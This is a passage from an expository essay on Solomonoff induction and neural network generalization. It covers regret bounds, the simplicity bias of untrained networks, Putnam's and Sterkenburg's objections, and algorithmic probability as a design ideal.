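Errors of this order can occur. Suppose a task always produces the same binary sequence, and the mixture gives some beginning of that sequence a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that a network copies the mixture, except that after this beginning it gives each of the next 10,000 symbols of the sequence a probability of 50 per cent. At most one training sequence in a million reaches any of these altered forecasts, and each altered forecast adds at most one bit to the expected loss on the sequences that reach it. The average loss therefore rises by at most 0.01 bits, yet on this task the network's forecasts are no better than chance for 10,000 rounds.

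The altered network still dominates the mixture, but only with a constant of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Dominance with a reasonable constant limits the extra loss on every sequence, whereas training limits only the average extra loss over the training data. By the same theory, the extra squared error averaged over all tasks, weighted by their shares of training, is at most 0.7·η, or 0.007 in this example. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and badly on a rare task.

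Changing the training data can help. If a test gives each task at most C times its share of the training data, the network's average squared error exceeds that of a mixture with the test's own weights by at most

0.7·(√(log₂ C) + √(C·η))².

Suppose every task in a test comes from a family that makes up 0.1 per cent of the training data. If η is 0.01, the limit is about 28. Raising the family's share to 10 per cent lowers the limit to about 3, provided training remains equally accurate. The condition on C is a form of dominance between two sets of weights, but here the constant also multiplies the training error.

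The theory gives no limit for a task with no weight in the training data. In the experiments with random programs, there was some transfer to other tasks, but the gain on algorithmic tasks was small. The training loss also covers only the first 256 symbols. LSTMs and transformers were trained on the same data, so the architecture must explain why only the LSTMs handled longer sequences.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* draws a similar conclusion. Even a perfect fit to data from a universal prior doesn't determine what a network predicts for unseen inputs, so random programs alone can't explain why these networks generalize. The paper also mentions two newer experiments. Cowsik and colleagues (2026) let the generator of random programs evolve together with the network. Shaw and colleagues (2026) train a network to approximate the minimum description length principle,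 which favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

### The prior of an untrained network

A network already favours some functions before it sees any data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that it favours simple functions, and that this bias helps explain why networks with far more parameters than data points still generalize. The details are in a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*

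The preprint's main experiments use functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function corresponds to a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The frequency of each function estimates its probability under the network's prior.

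They measured a function's complexity by applying a Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm to its string. The measure depends on how many distinct "words" the algorithm needs in its dictionary, so a repetitive string has low complexity. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had used the same measure alongside others, such as the number of operations in a simplified logical formula. With the standard settings, the probability of a function fell roughly like 2^(−K) as its complexity K increased.

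Mingard and colleagues then weakened this bias by drawing the parameters from a distribution eight times as wide. They trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until each made no errors on them, then tested both on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions consistent with the training data did no better than chance.

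The weaker bias still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, and a bias of 2^(−K) only just cancels this growth. If the probabilities fell like 2^(−0.8K) instead, the functions of complexity 100 would together be about a thousand times as probable as those of complexity 50. A network with that prior would usually fit the training data with a function that was too complex.

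Dominance can't explain the difference between the two networks. The architecture can represent all 2¹²⁸ functions, so both priors give each function a positive probability. Because there are finitely many functions, the two priors dominate each other. The same is true between each of them and the uniform prior, under which the observed answers give no information about unseen inputs. The uniform prior's regret against any other prior is at most 128 bits, but this bound equals its total loss on the 128 answers.

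Wider parameter distributions also led to more errors when the researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. In a test with digits, the difference shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the labels, which made the target more complex. They could not make the bias towards simplicity much stronger than it normally is, so the experiments don't show whether a stronger bias would help. The researchers leave open whether the resemblance to Solomonoff's prior is more than superficial.

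### Background information in the prior

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that a learner cannot get its first bias from data. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and the learner has seen it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The function x fits the data, and so does the remainder of x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) after division by 19, but the first returns 0 for 0 and the second returns 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help, because the list of functions a learner meets is itself an unknown function, to which the same count applies.

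The proposed bias is towards predictors that are accessible, meaning that a short program could produce them from information the learner already has. The formal version gives the universal machine a store of background information q, such as a snapshot of the internet. Let M^q be the resulting universal prior. Its regret on data x against a predictor with program p is at most

log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)) bits, up to a constant,

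where M^(p,q) is the prior of a machine that can consult both p and q. The bound is thus the number of bits that access to p would save a learner that already had q.

For example, a language model might take up 800 million bits, but if a 500-bit command can download it from q, M^q's regret against the model is at most about 500 bits. A predictor that contained next year's football results could have a much larger advantage over M^q. But no short program can reliably generate those results from q, even with random input, so a designer cannot build that predictor now.

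This makes the guarantee much more relevant to practical methods, but the improvement comes entirely from the size of the constant. If q holds a finite amount of information, an ordinary universal machine can run a program that includes a copy of q. M^q and the ordinary universal prior therefore dominate each other, so dominance gives no reason to prefer the one with access to the internet.

### Why approximation loses the guarantee

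M^q is also uncomputable, so an engineer can only approximate it. Putnam's argument applies to any trained network, because a network is a computable predictor. With 17 symbols, the network loses at least log₂ 17 (about 4.09) bits per symbol on the sequence that the argument constructs for it, which is no better than uniform guessing. If the network was trained on data generated by random programs and the training run is reproducible, the program for this sequence needs little more than the training code, because it can regenerate the data instead of storing it.

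The universal prior's guarantee was supposed to hold for every computable source, without any judgement about which data are likely. An engineer can reasonably reply that nobody will meet this sequence in practice, but that reply depends on such a judgement.

Sterkenburg also objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the universal prior for some choice of machine. Machine B from the section on Solomonoff's prior is an example. It imitates an ordinary machine only if its input starts with a thousand 0s, so an approximation that considers only inputs shorter than a thousand bits will treat the data as tosses of a fair coin and learn nothing. A high enough limit on input length would fix this for machine B, but for any limit there is another machine with the same fault.

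Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that Sven Neth posed in 2023. When critics object that nobody can compute the universal prior, its defenders answer that people can approximate it. When critics object that it depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, defenders answer that the forecasts of all universal priors converge as data accumulate. Neth argues that defenders can't give both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge.

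For example, suppose one approximation mixes a fair coin with "all 1s", and another mixes a fair coin with "alternate between 0 and 1". If the data alternate forever, the second soon gives each correct next symbol a probability close to 1. The first rules out "all 1s" after the first 0 and gives each symbol a probability of 50 per cent from then on. The predictions of two universal priors would converge on this sequence, because both priors give the alternating pattern a positive weight. Larger approximations would include that pattern, but each would still miss others.

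A defender could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that dominate one another. But every computable prior gives probability zero to at least one infinite computable sequence, and priors that dominate one another give zero to the same sequences, so the defender would need a reason to rule out those sequences in advance. Another response is that the uncomputable prior represents the learner's real beliefs and the approximation is just a way of calculating them. This doesn't help someone choosing between two machines, since a machine can act only on the forecasts it computes.

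### An ideal for designers

Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction, and an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Grau-Moya and colleagues use algorithmic probability to argue for large networks and diverse data, and suggest adding the output of random programs to existing training sets. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* gives this some support, provided that the tasks people care about keep a substantial share of the data. Young describes the ideal way to learn from such data as a mixture over universal machines, but concedes that this is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's method and may be just as impractical.

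*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes a more modest goal for a general-purpose system: low regret against any expert that needs much less computing power than the system does. This avoids Putnam's argument, because the predictor that bets against the system needs at least roughly as much computation as the system. In principle, a system could reach the goal by running every program within fixed limits and mixing their forecasts. But there could be about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, so a practical system would have to find a shortcut, and a trained network may be such a shortcut.

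Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal of a universal prior describes machine learning, since any method engineers might invent approximates some universal prior. Sterkenburg also thinks the ideal adds little guidance beyond the advice to include many hypotheses. It does not determine which universal machine to use or which approximation will do better on limited data, and any argument that settled those questions would be an argument for a particular inductive bias. On this view, the finding that networks favour compressible functions is a useful starting point, and the next step is to find out which kinds of data suit that bias.

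Sterkenburg is right that the ideal gives no basis for choosing between two approximations. But the advice to include more hypotheses has had some practical use, since it led to the experiments in which networks trained on random programs improved slightly on other tasks. Engineers can test whether the advice is worth following by training the same network with and without such data and comparing its forecasts on the tasks they care about.
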